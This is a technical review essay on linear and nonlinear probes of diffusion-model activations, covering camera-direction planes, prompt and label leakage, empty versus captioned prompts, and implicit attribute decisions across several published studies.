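Ding used rendered scenes, each with a red sphere and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. For every camera position, the renderer adjusts the zoom and orientation so that the centres of the spheres land on the same two pixels, so a probe can't use those positions to predict the camera's direction. Sizes, shading, shadows and the floor pattern still change with the view. The label $\alpha$ is the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the line joining the spheres.

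The 48 scenes differ in the size and spacing of their two spheres. The camera follows six circles and four ellipses around each pair, with 14 views per path. Ding fitted probes on the circles in 33 scenes, used 7 scenes to choose the layer and noise level, and tested on the remaining 8.

Ding added noise to each picture, ran PixArt-α once, and averaged the activations of the tokens in a small square at the centre of each sphere. This gives a vector $a$ for the red sphere and $b$ for the blue one. The results below use the difference, $h = a - b$, unless otherwise noted. Ding used the same noise for all views of a scene and the same prompt for every picture, "a scene containing two geometric objects".

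### One plane for all scenes

An ordinary probe predicts the label from the activation. Ding's main probe goes the other way and predicts the activation from the label. It starts by subtracting from each activation the average over all views on the same camera path. The remainder, $\tilde h$, should then follow

$$\tilde h(\alpha) \approx W\begin{bmatrix}\cos\alpha\\ \sin\alpha\end{bmatrix}.$$

The two columns of the matrix $W$ are directions in activation space that span a plane. As the camera circles the spheres, the predicted activation traces an ellipse in that plane. The formula uses the cosine and sine of the angle instead of the angle itself so that 359° and 1° give nearby predictions. It also uses the same $W$ for every scene, so it would fit badly if the network encoded viewing direction differently for each pair of spheres.

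The $R^2$ of this probe is the share of the variation in the centred activations of test scenes that the formula explains. It differs from the $R^2$ of a probe that predicts labels. Activations can vary for many reasons and still contain precise information about direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the plane explains only 52% of the variation, yet an ordinary linear probe estimates $\alpha$ from a single picture with an average error of 2.1°.

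In PixArt-α, at step $t = 200$ of 1,000, the plane's $R^2$ is 0.297 at the input and 0.416 after block 5, then jumps to 0.713 after block 6. When Ding shuffled the labels, $R^2$ fell to zero.

### Three prompts with nearly the same score

Ding repeated the layer scan with an empty prompt and with the descriptive prompt "a red sphere and a blue sphere on a checkered floor". The table gives $R^2$ for half the layers Ding reported.

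| Layer | Generic prompt | Empty prompt | Descriptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Block 5 | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| Block 6 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.718 |
| Block 8 | 0.493 | 0.476 | 0.489 |
| Block 12 | 0.514 | 0.494 | 0.523 |
| Block 27 | 0.414 | 0.406 | 0.406 |

The scores at the input are identical because the text has not yet entered the network. The largest gap at any reported layer is 0.029, between the empty and descriptive prompts at block 12. Even these gaps may not come entirely from the text, since Ding used three random noise seeds for the generic prompt and only one for each of the others.

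The design of the experiment explains much of this stability. Within each run, the same prompt accompanies every picture, so it can't help anyone tell one camera direction from another. The probe also removes most of what a prompt could do to the activations. If a new prompt adds a shift $\delta_i$ to the activation of view $i$, subtracting the path's average leaves

$$\tilde h_i + (\delta_i - \bar\delta),$$

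where $\bar\delta$ is the average shift along the path. A shift that is the same for every view disappears completely. Taking the difference between the spheres has already removed any shift that affects both of them equally. So a prompt can change the score only through effects that differ between the spheres and also vary with the view.

Noise had a much larger effect than the prompt. When Ding gave each view its own noise instead of sharing it within a scene, $R^2$ at block 6 fell from 0.713 to 0.339, a drop more than 40 times the largest difference between prompts at that block. Shared noise affects all the views on a path in similar ways, so subtracting the average removes part of its effect, whereas independent noise disturbs each view differently. If the variation due to direction stayed the same size, the total variation must have roughly doubled (0.713/0.339 ≈ 2.1).

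The noise experiment let the noise vary from view to view, while the prompt experiment changed the text for all views at once, so their results do not show that the network is 40 times more sensitive to noise than to text. The equivalent prompt test would give each view its own caption. Ding did not run that test, and the centring step would offer much less protection in it.

The prompt check covers only $t = 200$, a noise level that also made a stable result more likely. At that step the picture is still about 1.4 times as strong as the noise, so most of the scene is still available to the network. By $t = 800$ the noise is more than 20 times as strong as the picture, and the network may have to rely more on the text.

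### What a refitted plane cannot show

Ding describes the check as a repeat of the scan, which suggests fitting a new $W$ for each prompt. If so, the table contains only refitted scores, and frozen transfer remains untested. If the empty prompt moved the whole pattern into a plane perpendicular to the original one, a new $W$ would still reach an $R^2$ of about 0.71, but the old $W$ would predict variation in the wrong directions and score about −0.71. Nothing suggests that PixArt-α behaves like this, but these scores don't rule it out.

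Ding did test whether a plane fitted on one set of scenes still works, without refitting, when the scene's appearance changes. At block 6 and $t = 50$, a plane fitted on the standard spheres explained 51% of the variation in scenes with other colours, compared with 52% for a plane fitted on those scenes. On cylinders, the original plane explained only 22% and the refitted one 35%. The same calculation on the activations from the three prompts would show whether the plane itself changes with the prompt.

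Even that test would be lenient, because it would subtract new averages under the new prompt and so correct for any constant shift, whereas someone using a probe on a single picture has no such average. Ding also fitted ordinary linear probes that estimate $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$ from one uncentred activation, which here contains both spheres' full vectors instead of their difference. The prompt table does not cover these probes, which are more vulnerable to a constant shift. If a new prompt added a constant of length 0.2 to an estimate of length 1, the decoded direction could turn by as much as 11.5°, compared with the PixArt-α probe's average error of 4.6° on familiar camera paths.

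The study's main conclusion rests on these single-picture probes. Ding fitted them on the circles and applied them unchanged to the ellipses, some of which pass through positions far from any training camera. For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows. Its average error was 2.4° at positions close to the training cameras and 63.4° at distant ones, while the PixArt-α probe had errors of 4.5° and 6.5°. The network's accuracy near the training cameras could not have shown that it would fail at distant positions. Similarly, a probe's accuracy under one prompt cannot show whether it will work under others.

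None of the three prompts mentions the viewpoint, correctly or incorrectly, so the check doesn't cover prompts such as "a view from behind". In pictures of scanned household objects, the shared plane's $R^2$ was also 0.00 at block 6 in PixArt-α, so there was no common plane that a prompt could disturb.

### Comparing generators that received different inputs

Ding compared eight models, four of which are diffusion models. These four did not all receive the same kind of condition.

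| Generator | Condition | Plane's $R^2$ | Error far from training cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Generic prompt | 0.71 | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Empty prompt | 0.87 | 22.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Empty prompt | 0.52 | 7.7° |
| DiT-XL/2 | Null class | 0.68 | 8.3° |

For the plane, the mismatch between PixArt-α and the two Stable Diffusion models is easy to fix, because the prompt check includes a PixArt-α score with an empty prompt (0.710). Using that score doesn't change the ranking of the three text-to-image models. DiT-XL/2 takes no text, so its null class is the closest available match, but its score is so close to PixArt-α's that their confidence intervals overlap anyway.

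The errors in the last column can't be corrected in the same way, because Ding did not repeat the single-picture probes with other prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 did poorly with an empty prompt, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 also had an empty prompt and did about as well as PixArt-α. The prompt could still matter more in Stable Diffusion 3, where joint attention lets text and image tokens change each other. Ding also ran that model without T5, one of its three text encoders. The gap might come from the architecture, the text input or the training data, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The study's other four models are image encoders that take no prompt, so comparing them with the generators adds another difference in input.

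### Depth probes fitted across hundreds of prompts

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, an influential earlier study, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents depth even though its training included no depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each, using a different prompt for every picture. The prompts came from a collection of captioned images that had also been used to fine-tune the generator. After removing pictures that were offensive, corrupted or flat-looking, or that had no clear main object, they used 246 of the remaining 617 for training and 371 for testing.

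These pictures had no human labels, so two other networks generated labels from the finished pictures. MiDaS estimated the relative depth of each pixel, and TRACER marked the salient object, the part of the picture most likely to attract a viewer's attention. Chen and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each of the generator's 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. Each probe applied the same weights at every position to produce a coarse map, which the researchers enlarged to the size of the picture.

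They scored the object maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They scored depth with the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Source of activations | Step | Dice, salient object | Error, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
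| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

By step 5 the probes performed nearly as well as they ever would, although the picture still looked like noise to a person. The comparison with random weights shows that the probes weren't just finding chance patterns in a large set of numbers. The autoencoder's poor scores at step 5 suggest that the generator had formed a layout that was not yet easy to read from the compressed picture.

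This design partly tests whether the probes transfer between prompts. With their weights fixed after training, the probes worked on 371 pictures made from other captions. But all the captions came from the same source, so the probes could still fail with an empty prompt, which Chen and colleagues did not test. They also do not specify whether they recorded the prompted or the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance, which makes their scores hard to compare with later work.

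Prompt leakage is also possible, because a caption for a portrait makes a large figure in the middle of the picture likely. The study doesn't compare the probe with one that sees only the caption. However, leakage alone can't easily explain the object maps. The probe uses the same weights everywhere, so text that affected every position equally would produce the same prediction across the picture. The probe can trace a person's limbs or the legs of a chair only if the activations differ from place to place. A caption doesn't contain those outlines, though it may have helped the generator arrive at the layout.

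Interventions give better evidence that the layout representation does more than reflect the caption. Chen and colleagues shifted an object's map by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the generator's activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted map. According to the project's website, they left the prompt, starting noise, random seed and model weights unchanged. The new pictures had a median Dice score of 0.69 against the shifted maps, compared with 0.46 for the originals. Similar changes to the depth map during the first three steps gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the originals. Because the prompt stayed the same, it could not have caused the objects to move.

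Ding's interventions on camera direction were less successful. Removing the plane's information at block 6 raised the error of probes at the next block from 6.7° to 36.6°, so later computation depends on it. But when Ding set the plane to a new direction throughout generation, requesting turns of 90° and 180°, the view in the finished picture turned by at most about 7°. This result covers only the 8 of 16 test pictures that the generator could reproduce faithfully without any edit. The edit mostly changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture.

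One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues changed activations across the whole picture, while Ding changed only the tokens at the two spheres. Much of the evidence about perspective lies in the floor and background, which Ding did not edit.

### Empty prompts for photographs

Later work on 3D properties mostly used existing photographs and videos instead of generated pictures, often with an empty prompt. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2024), Zhan, Zheng and colleagues set out one procedure for testing many properties. Each test is a yes-or-no question about two annotated regions of a photograph, such as whether one is farther away than the other or is the other's shadow. For Stable Diffusion, they added noise to each photograph eight times, ran the network with an empty prompt (stated in one sentence of the appendix),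 and averaged the eight activations.

A linear classifier received the difference between the two regions' average activations, or the absolute difference when the order of the regions didn't matter. Zhan and colleagues chose the layer and noise level separately for each property on validation photographs. On the test photographs, Stable Diffusion reached these AUROCs:

| Question about two regions | AUROC |
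|---|---|
| Is one farther away? | 0.996 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 0.963 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 0.954 |
| Does one support the other? | 0.921 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 0.860 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 0.848 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 0.836 |

The prompt was empty, so leakage from it can't explain these scores. The protocol has only one prompt condition, so it doesn't test whether the scores would change with a caption. There is some reason to expect similar scores, because subtracting one region's activations from the other's cancels much of any shift that a prompt adds to both. That reason would not apply to a caption that names one of the two regions and changes its activations more than the other's.

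Depth would be a poor property for testing whether changing the prompt affects a probe. Zhan and colleagues kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and even OpenCLIP, an image-text encoder, scored 0.992. The question is so easy that a moderate loss of information might hardly affect the score. A change would be easier to detect with the harder questions about materials and hidden objects.

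Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, also used an empty text prompt when they trained probes on video generators to recover depth, camera positions and the 3D coordinates of visible points. Their probe was a shallow transformer, so it could compute more of the answer itself than a linear probe could. On a set of cluttered scenes, probing the activations of the video generator WAN2.1-14B gave a depth error of 0.323, compared with 0.514 for Fast3R, a network trained specifically for 3D reconstruction. Some video generators also take a starting image, and Huang and colleagues gave those the first frame of the video, so they received a clean picture of the scene even though the text prompt was empty.

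In *Generation Models Know Space*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) feed activations from a smaller WAN2.1 video model into a language model that answers questions about 3D scenes. They say they run the video model with an empty prompt so that the activations depend only on the visual input and on what the model has learned. This rules out leakage, but it doesn't show that an empty prompt gives the most useful activations. In their main experiments, they compared different noise levels, layers and ways of combining the activations with the language model's own visual input, but kept the prompt empty.

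## Recognising photographs with captions, generic phrases and empty prompts

A caption usually names the main object in a picture, which is what a recognition probe has to identify, but it rarely gives the camera's angle. Prompt leakage is therefore a much bigger risk here than it was for scene geometry. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) compared an empty prompt, a generic phrase and a caption that names the likely class for this task.

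### Pets, aircraft and everyday objects

Kim and colleagues added noise to labelled photographs, ran each one through Stable Diffusion 1.5 once, and trained a classifier on the activations. They compared prompts on three datasets. Oxford-IIIT Pet is labelled by cat or dog breed, FGVC-Aircraft by aircraft model, and Caltech-101 by broader categories, such as elephants and sailing ships.

They recorded activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, where the grid is smallest, and at the first three decoder blocks, which enlarge it again. Their classifier has four convolutional layers and about 40 million weights, so it can learn much more complex functions of the activations than a linear probe can.

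*Revelio* used an empty prompt by default. For the captions, the researchers used CLIP to find the class name that best matched each photograph, then put that name into a sentence such as "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet". The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly at step 25 of 1,000, where there is very little noise, as reported in the paper's supplement.

| Layer | Pets, empty | Pets, caption | Aircraft, empty | Aircraft, caption | Caltech, empty | Caltech, caption |
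|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 70.0 | 85.3 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 87.6 | 91.3 |
| Decoder block 1 | 73.3 | 84.2 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| Decoder block 2 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 87.7 | 91.1 |
| Decoder block 3 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 81.1 | 82.7 |

The supplement covers four noise levels, which makes 16 comparisons for each dataset. Captions raised accuracy in every comparison for pets and Caltech-101. For aircraft, they raised it in 10 and lowered it in 6. At decoder block 2, which gave the best aircraft scores, captions lowered accuracy at three of the four noise levels.

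The main paper reports a loss of 0.09 points on aircraft, but it compares the best score with an empty prompt (65.07%, at step 25) with the best score with captions (64.98%, at step 100). When both are measured at step 25, the loss is 1.38 points.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer and step, but they don't report testing whether classifiers trained on one kind of prompt work on another without retraining.

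### CLIP's answer inside the caption

Kim and colleagues conclude that precise text improves the activations because targeted prompts align better with the features that distinguish the classes. They also concede that a prompt containing information about the object gives a model an "unfair advantage". A caption that names the class feeds CLIP's answer into the generator, and the classifier may only be recovering that answer from the activations.

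The pet results fit this simpler explanation well. At step 25, the gap between the best and worst layers is 18.6 points with an empty prompt but only 6.5 with captions. The bottleneck gains 15.3 points from captions and decoder block 2 only 2.1, as expected if captions gave every layer the same hint and the weakest layer had the most room to improve.

The gains also grow with noise. At step 200 they are larger in all four layers, reaching 18.4 points at the bottleneck. CLIP classified the clean photograph, so the caption carries information about the picture that the noise can't damage. That could explain the larger gains, but a caption could also help the generator interpret a noisier image.

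CLIP's own accuracy is the most telling comparison. The main paper lists two versions of CLIP, which identify 85.4% and 94.4% of the pets without a diffusion model. A classifier that took its answer from the caption alone would be as accurate as the version that produced the captions. Kim and colleagues don't name that version, but the bottleneck's scores with captions, 84.3% to 86.4%, are close to the weaker version's. Even the best score with captions, 91.0%, is below the stronger version's.

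On aircraft, the same two versions of CLIP are right only 19.3% and 42.8% of the time. If the captions came from a similar version, most of them named the wrong aircraft. A newly trained classifier can learn to give unreliable captions little weight, which would explain why accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points. A classifier trained on reliable captions and then used unchanged would not have learned to do this.

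Kim and colleagues suggest other reasons for the aircraft results, such as the rarity of aircraft model names in the generator's training captions. Captions with the correct names would help to decide between these explanations. Accuracy should rise sharply if CLIP's mistakes caused the results, but not much if the names were too rare in training for the generator to learn them.

Researchers disagree about why layers differ. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences to the level of detail each layer represents, with coarse layout at the bottleneck, breed-specific features in decoder block 2 and texture in block 3. That would explain why naming the breed helps recognition most at the bottleneck. In diffusion transformers, however, Meng and colleagues argue that recognition scores fall in later layers largely because the network adds the signal it has to predict, which overwhelms the information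 about meaning without removing it. The layer that gains most from a caption in a U-Net may therefore have no counterpart in a transformer.

### A generic phrase does worse than no text

The supplement to *Revelio* also reports a test with the phrase "a photo of a pet" in place of the empty prompt, using decoder block 2. Accuracy on pets fell by 3.14% at step 25 and 3.13% at step 200. These are relative changes, since the same table lists a rise from 88.61% to 90.68% with captions as 2.34. The generic phrase therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points, from 88.6% to roughly 85.8%.

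This comparison is easier to interpret than the one with captions because every photograph received the same phrase, so leakage cannot explain the difference. A constant shift in the activations is also an unlikely cause if the classifier was newly trained for the phrase. The phrase more likely changed how the generator processed the photographs, perhaps by adding the same "pet" content to every breed, which made their activations more alike.

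Kim and colleagues take the result as evidence that more specific text gives better activations, but specificity alone can't explain the ranking, because the empty prompt is the least specific of the three and still beat the generic phrase. More plausibly, the generator handles empty prompts well because its training included them, and the caption's advantage comes at least partly from CLIP's output. The evidence for the drop is narrow, covering only one phrase, one layer and one dataset. However, the drop recurs at both noise levels, which makes an accident of training less likely.

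### Controls that would separate the explanations

A researcher could run the generator with an empty prompt and give the name CLIP chose directly to the classifier, along with the generator's activations. If the classifier then scored as well as it does with captions, the caption score could be explained without assuming that the text improved the generator's handling of the picture. *Revelio* reports CLIP's accuracy alone but does not test this combination.

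Shuffling the captions among the photographs would test whether specific text helps even when it doesn't describe the picture. The classifier would be trained and scored on photographs paired with other photographs' captions, which would be just as specific but carry no information about the picture. Any remaining advantage over the generic phrase would have to come from the style of the text.

Wrong captions are most informative with a classifier that has already been trained on correct ones. If it is given a photograph of a Samoyed with a caption naming a Siamese cat, its prediction shows whether it relies on the photograph or the caption. CLIP's mistakes already provide such cases, so a researcher could begin by separately scoring the photographs that CLIP got wrong.

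The choice of wrong name matters, as *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) shows. Its method, Diffusion Classifier, runs the generator on each photograph with every candidate class name, so the prompts don't reveal the answer. It then chooses the name that gives the smallest error in predicting the noise. Accuracy on two similar cat breeds, Birman and Ragdoll, was only 45%, because Stable Diffusion produced very similar pictures for both names. It rose to 85% after further training of the generator on these breeds. Swapping "Birman" for "Ragdoll" in a caption might therefore change the activations very little, and a classifier could pass that test while still depending heavily on the text.

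The best control may be the one Yamamoto and colleagues used, which was to probe for something the text leaves out, such as the animal's pose or the colour of its collar. If naming the breed improves the generator's representation of the picture, some of these properties should also become easier to read. If only breed recognition improves, the caption has probably just supplied the breed.

### Captions for segmentation and depth

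The idea that an empty prompt leaves some of a generator's ability unused predates *Revelio*. In *Open-Vocabulary Panoptic Segmentation with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built ODISE, a system that divides a photograph into labelled regions covering every object and background area. They kept Stable Diffusion frozen and trained a separate network on its activations, using COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. They tested four kinds of text input on COCO and on ADE20K, another collection. They scored the results by panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the accuracy of both outlines and labels.

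| Text input | ADE20K | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 21.8 | 43.5 |
| Captions from a model not trained on COCO captions | 22.2 | 44.0 |
| Captions from BLIP, trained on COCO captions | 22.3 | 44.1 |
| Vector computed from CLIP's encoding of the picture | 23.3 | 44.2 |

Xu and colleagues call empty text clearly suboptimal, but written captions added only 0.4 to 0.6 points. On a different measure for countable objects in COCO, captions from one of the two captioners lowered the score from 37.0 to 36.3.

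The largest gain came from replacing the encoded caption with a vector that a small trained network produces from CLIP's encoding of the photograph. This gives the generator visual information from CLIP and adds a component that can adapt to the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. ODISE also combines its labels with CLIP's classification of each region, whatever the text input. CLIP may therefore already supply the classes that a caption would name, which could explain why captions made so little difference.

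In *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2023) found larger effects. They trained the generator along with the network that reads its activations, so their results do not come from frozen probes. Their baseline prompt for every picture was a list of all the class names in the dataset. They replaced this list with a caption written for each picture by BLIP-2, an automatic captioner.

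The researchers scored segmentation by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover, then averaging over classes. Captions raised this score from 83.1 to 87.1 on Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, and from 53.7 to 54.8 on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Captions reduced to their nouns worked about as well as complete ones, so the researchers then gave the model the true list of classes in each picture, which raised the scores to 89.9 on Pascal VOC and 72.0 on ADE20K.

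The jump on ADE20K shows how much of segmentation is deciding which classes are present. Given a list of the right names, the model only has to locate each class. Kondapaneni and colleagues also corrupted the true lists by removing correct names and adding false ones, then trained a new model on each version with a short schedule. The table gives the ADE20K scores.

| Share of listed names that are correct | Half of the classes present are listed | Three-quarters are listed | All are listed |
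|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 49.5 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Three-quarters | 49.2 | 51.5 | 58.6 |
| All | 50.2 | 54.8 | 63.3 |

Missing class names lowered the score more than false ones did. When a list omitted half of the classes in the picture, removing its false names raised the score by less than a point. BLIP-2's captions scored 50.2 on the same schedule, the same as a list that had no false names but omitted half of the true ones. A model with an empty prompt scored 41.5, but part of the difference may come from a change in how the researchers scaled the compressed pictures. That change alone added 2.4 points to a similar model's score.

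Kondapaneni and colleagues go too far when they infer that the generator's activations do not naturally identify concepts without guidance from text. Kim and colleagues identified 88.6% of the pets with an empty prompt and a frozen generator. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation using a few active units out of many (here, 32 of 81,920). Some units responded mainly to a single breed, such as Keeshonds, even though the autoencoder received no labels and the prompts were empty.

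The depth results are better evidence that captions can do more than supply the answer. On indoor photographs, captions reduced the typical depth error by about 4%, from 0.235 to 0.225. A caption doesn't give distances, though mentioning a bathroom or a lecture hall makes some distances more likely. The baseline already received the type of room, so the caption must have contributed something else. However, the generator was also trained on the task, so it is unclear whether the same captions would help a probe on a frozen generator.

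After training a model on true lists for Pascal VOC, Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested it with the names of all the classes, whether or not they were in the picture. If a photograph showed a cow, adding "dog" and "sheep" made the model considerably more likely to label the cow's pixels as one of those animals. This is frozen transfer from correct prompts to partly false ones, and it fails as we would expect from the invented grid earlier.

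### Prompts for unfamiliar kinds of pictures

A prompt can also describe the kind of picture, such as a night photograph or a watercolour. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained models on daytime street scenes from Cityscapes and tested them on two sets of night photographs. They added a description of the new setting to the captions during both training and testing, so "a dark night photo" was true only of the test pictures. The test captions didn't otherwise mention night.

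| Addition to the caption | Dark Zurich | Nighttime Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| Correct description of the new setting | 39.1 | 56.9 |
| Related but wrong, "a foggy photo" | 41.9 | 56.9 |
| Unrelated, "a watercolor painting" | 42.3 | 55.1 |
| Token learned from the new pictures | 41.4 | 60.8 |

No addition to the captions improved the score on Dark Zurich, and the correct description lowered the score more than calling the night scenes watercolours did. On Nighttime Driving, only additions learned from unlabelled pictures of the new kind improved the score. The researchers report that wrong descriptions reduced performance on all their datasets, but when they tested object detection in comics, an unrelated description ("a dashcam photo") scored 32.0 on their main measure, while plain captions scored 31.1.

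In *Prompting Diffusion Representations for Cross-Domain Semantic Segmentation*, Gong, Danelljan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a segmentation network on street scenes from a video game and tested it on real photographs from Cityscapes. Every picture had the same list of 19 class names, so the prompt could not leak which classes were in the picture. With only this list, the score was 49.2. Adding "a GTA5 photo", which describes the game images, raised it to 51.4, and adding a description of the real photographs instead raised it to 50.9.

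Gong and colleagues then trained the network on each picture under several different descriptions and penalised it for changing its prediction when only the description changed. The score rose to 52.0. With irrelevant phrases such as "a sand photo" and "a water photo", it still reached 51.7, so most of the benefit came from varying the text, whatever it said. The same training could make a probe less sensitive to prompts, but Gong and colleagues tested their network on new kinds of pictures, not on new prompts.

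A longer list of 150 class names, most of them irrelevant to street scenes, slightly improved the score from 49.2 to 50.1, whereas extra names caused mistakes in the experiment with the cow. The difference probably lies in training. The street-scene network had the same long list for every picture from the start and could learn to ignore the irrelevant names, but the Pascal VOC model had only received names of things that were in the picture.

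### Generators that receive a class label

Some generators take a class label instead of text, which makes the problem easier to analyse. Let $\epsilon^*(z_t, c)$ be the best possible prediction of the noise for a noisy picture $z_t$ with label $c$. When the network receives the null class instead, the best it can do is average over the classes,

$$\epsilon^*(z_t,\varnothing) = \sum_c p(c\mid z_t)\,\epsilon^*(z_t,c),$$

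where $p(c\mid z_t)$ is the probability of each class given the noisy picture. To predict well without a label, the network needs something close to these probabilities, which means it has to recognise what is in the picture. With the true label, only one term of the sum matters. The network still has to find the object's position, pose and colour, but working out its class from the image would gain it nothing.

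Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found an effect of this kind in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained a diffusion transformer on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted a linear probe to the output of the first 12 of its 24 blocks. The probe was 57.5% accurate. When they retrained the generator without labels, accuracy rose to 62.5% (62.1% in their text), even though the generated pictures became much worse. They suggest that supplying the label reduces the network's need to encode the class, which agrees with the formula above.

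This experiment compares two separately trained generators, so it does not show how changing the label would affect a single frozen one. Later in the same series of experiments, a noise schedule that spent less time on very noisy pictures had an effect about as large as the label's, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 63.4%.

Removing the label input also doesn't guarantee that a generator has learned without labels. Class information had been entering through the autoencoder that compressed the pictures, which was trained with help from a network that had learned to classify ImageNet. When Chen, Liu and colleagues replaced it with an autoencoder trained without that help, the probe's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.4%.

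Supplying the true label during probing would make the score meaningless. These transformers turn the label into a vector that adjusts the activations in every block, so all pictures with the same label receive the same adjustment. A linear probe could learn to recognise that adjustment and would then appear accurate even on pure noise.

Yun, Alçalar and Akçakaya (2025) encountered this shortcut in *No Alignment Needed for Generation* when they trained a linear classifier together with a generator, hoping that easily separable classes would improve the pictures. They varied how often the classifier's branch received the null class instead of a real label. The scores below measure the distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better.

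| Share of null-class inputs | Distance from real pictures |
|---|---|
| No added classifier | 18.5 |
| 10% | 20.6 |
| 80% | 13.1 |
| 90% | 12.9 |
| 100% | 14.1 |

When the branch received a real label 90% of the time, the classifier relied on the label, and the pictures came out worse than with no classifier at all. Withholding the label most of the time forced the classifier to use the image. Withholding it 90% of the time worked better than always withholding it, which Yun and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between a branch that never receives labels and the main generator, which usually does. They judged the settings by picture quality and the classifier's training loss, so the table doesn't show how accurate a probe would be under each kind of label.

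Recent studies avoid the shortcut by probing under the null class. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) does so in all its representation tests, including classification and segmentation. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) gives the generator the null class instead of the true ImageNet label. It also standardises the validation activations using the training set's averages and spreads, a precaution Tsatsos took with language models.

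The null class prevents leakage, but it is rare in the generator's training and differs from normal use. The same network may encode less about the class when it receives a label.

The generator may also receive the picture in a form that makes recognition easy. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses the null class for every generator and gives the true labels only to the probes. Some of its generators work on features from DINO, the image-recognition network mentioned earlier, instead of pixels. These features retain strong class information even after the researchers add noise. A high probe score in the first few layers of such a generator may therefore reflect information already in the DINO features, so a probe fitted directly to the noisy input is a necessary baseline.

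## Attributes the prompt states and attributes the model chooses

A caption describes an existing photograph, but in ordinary use the prompt comes before the image, so the generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. "A photo of flowers" specifies no colour and "a photo of a person" specifies no gender, yet the generated flowers have a colour and the person usually looks male or female. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) call such outcomes implicit decisions and use linear probes to find where in the network they form.

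Earlier studies often located an attribute by feeding a different prompt, such as "image of a woman", to selected layers and checking whether the picture changed. Zaleska and colleagues argue that this method shows how a generator follows an instruction, which may differ from how it chooses a detail the prompt leaves out. If they are right, a probe fitted on explicit prompts might fail on generic ones, or the other way round.

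### Labels taken from the finished picture

The researchers generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts such as "photo of a person" and "a professional studio headshot of a person". At each step they recorded the activations of the attention layers and averaged them over positions. A classifier based on CLIP labelled each finished picture, for instance as a man or a woman. Using about 3,000 samples, they fitted a separate yes-or-no probe for each layer at each step.

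No prompt states the answer, so the most obvious kind of leakage is absent, but the wording could still hint at it. If "a professional studio headshot" produces more men than "portrait of a person in natural light", a probe could score slightly higher by recognising the wording. The scores are also plain accuracies, so their chance level depends on the mix of pictures. If 70% show men, always guessing "man" scores 70%.

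The label for every step comes from the finished image, so a poor probe score at an early step may only mean that the attribute is not yet fixed. The gender probes improved after the early steps, which fits Sammani and colleagues' finding that gender becomes fixed around the middle of generation.

### Self-attention and cross-attention

Image locations exchange information with each other in self-attention layers and take information from the text in cross-attention layers. Zaleska and colleagues found that probes predicted gender substantially better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and that both kinds did best around the middle of the U-Net. They reason that a generic prompt has no gender word for cross-attention to pass on, so the choice of gender must start from the random noise. Self-attention would then combine scattered cues, such as hairstyle and lipstick,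 into one consistent person.

Part of the gap follows from the arithmetic of cross-attention. Averaging one attention head's output over all image locations gives

$$\bar h = \sum_j \bar A_j v_j .$$

Every picture made from the same prompt has the same text values $v_j$, so the averages for a man and a woman can differ only in $\bar A_j$, the average weight on each text position. The values in a self-attention layer come from the image, so the averages there can differ in many more ways.

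This argument assumes that the researchers recorded each layer's own output, before the network adds it to the running activation. The gap suggests that they did, because the sum after a cross-attention layer would also include the output of the self-attention layer just before it.

Layer width may be a simpler explanation for the peak near the middle. The layers that the researchers eventually selected in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are among its widest, with 1,280 numbers per position compared with 320 or 640 elsewhere, and a wider layer gives a probe more numbers to use. Width can't explain the gap between self-attention and cross-attention, since both kinds of layer have the same width within a block.

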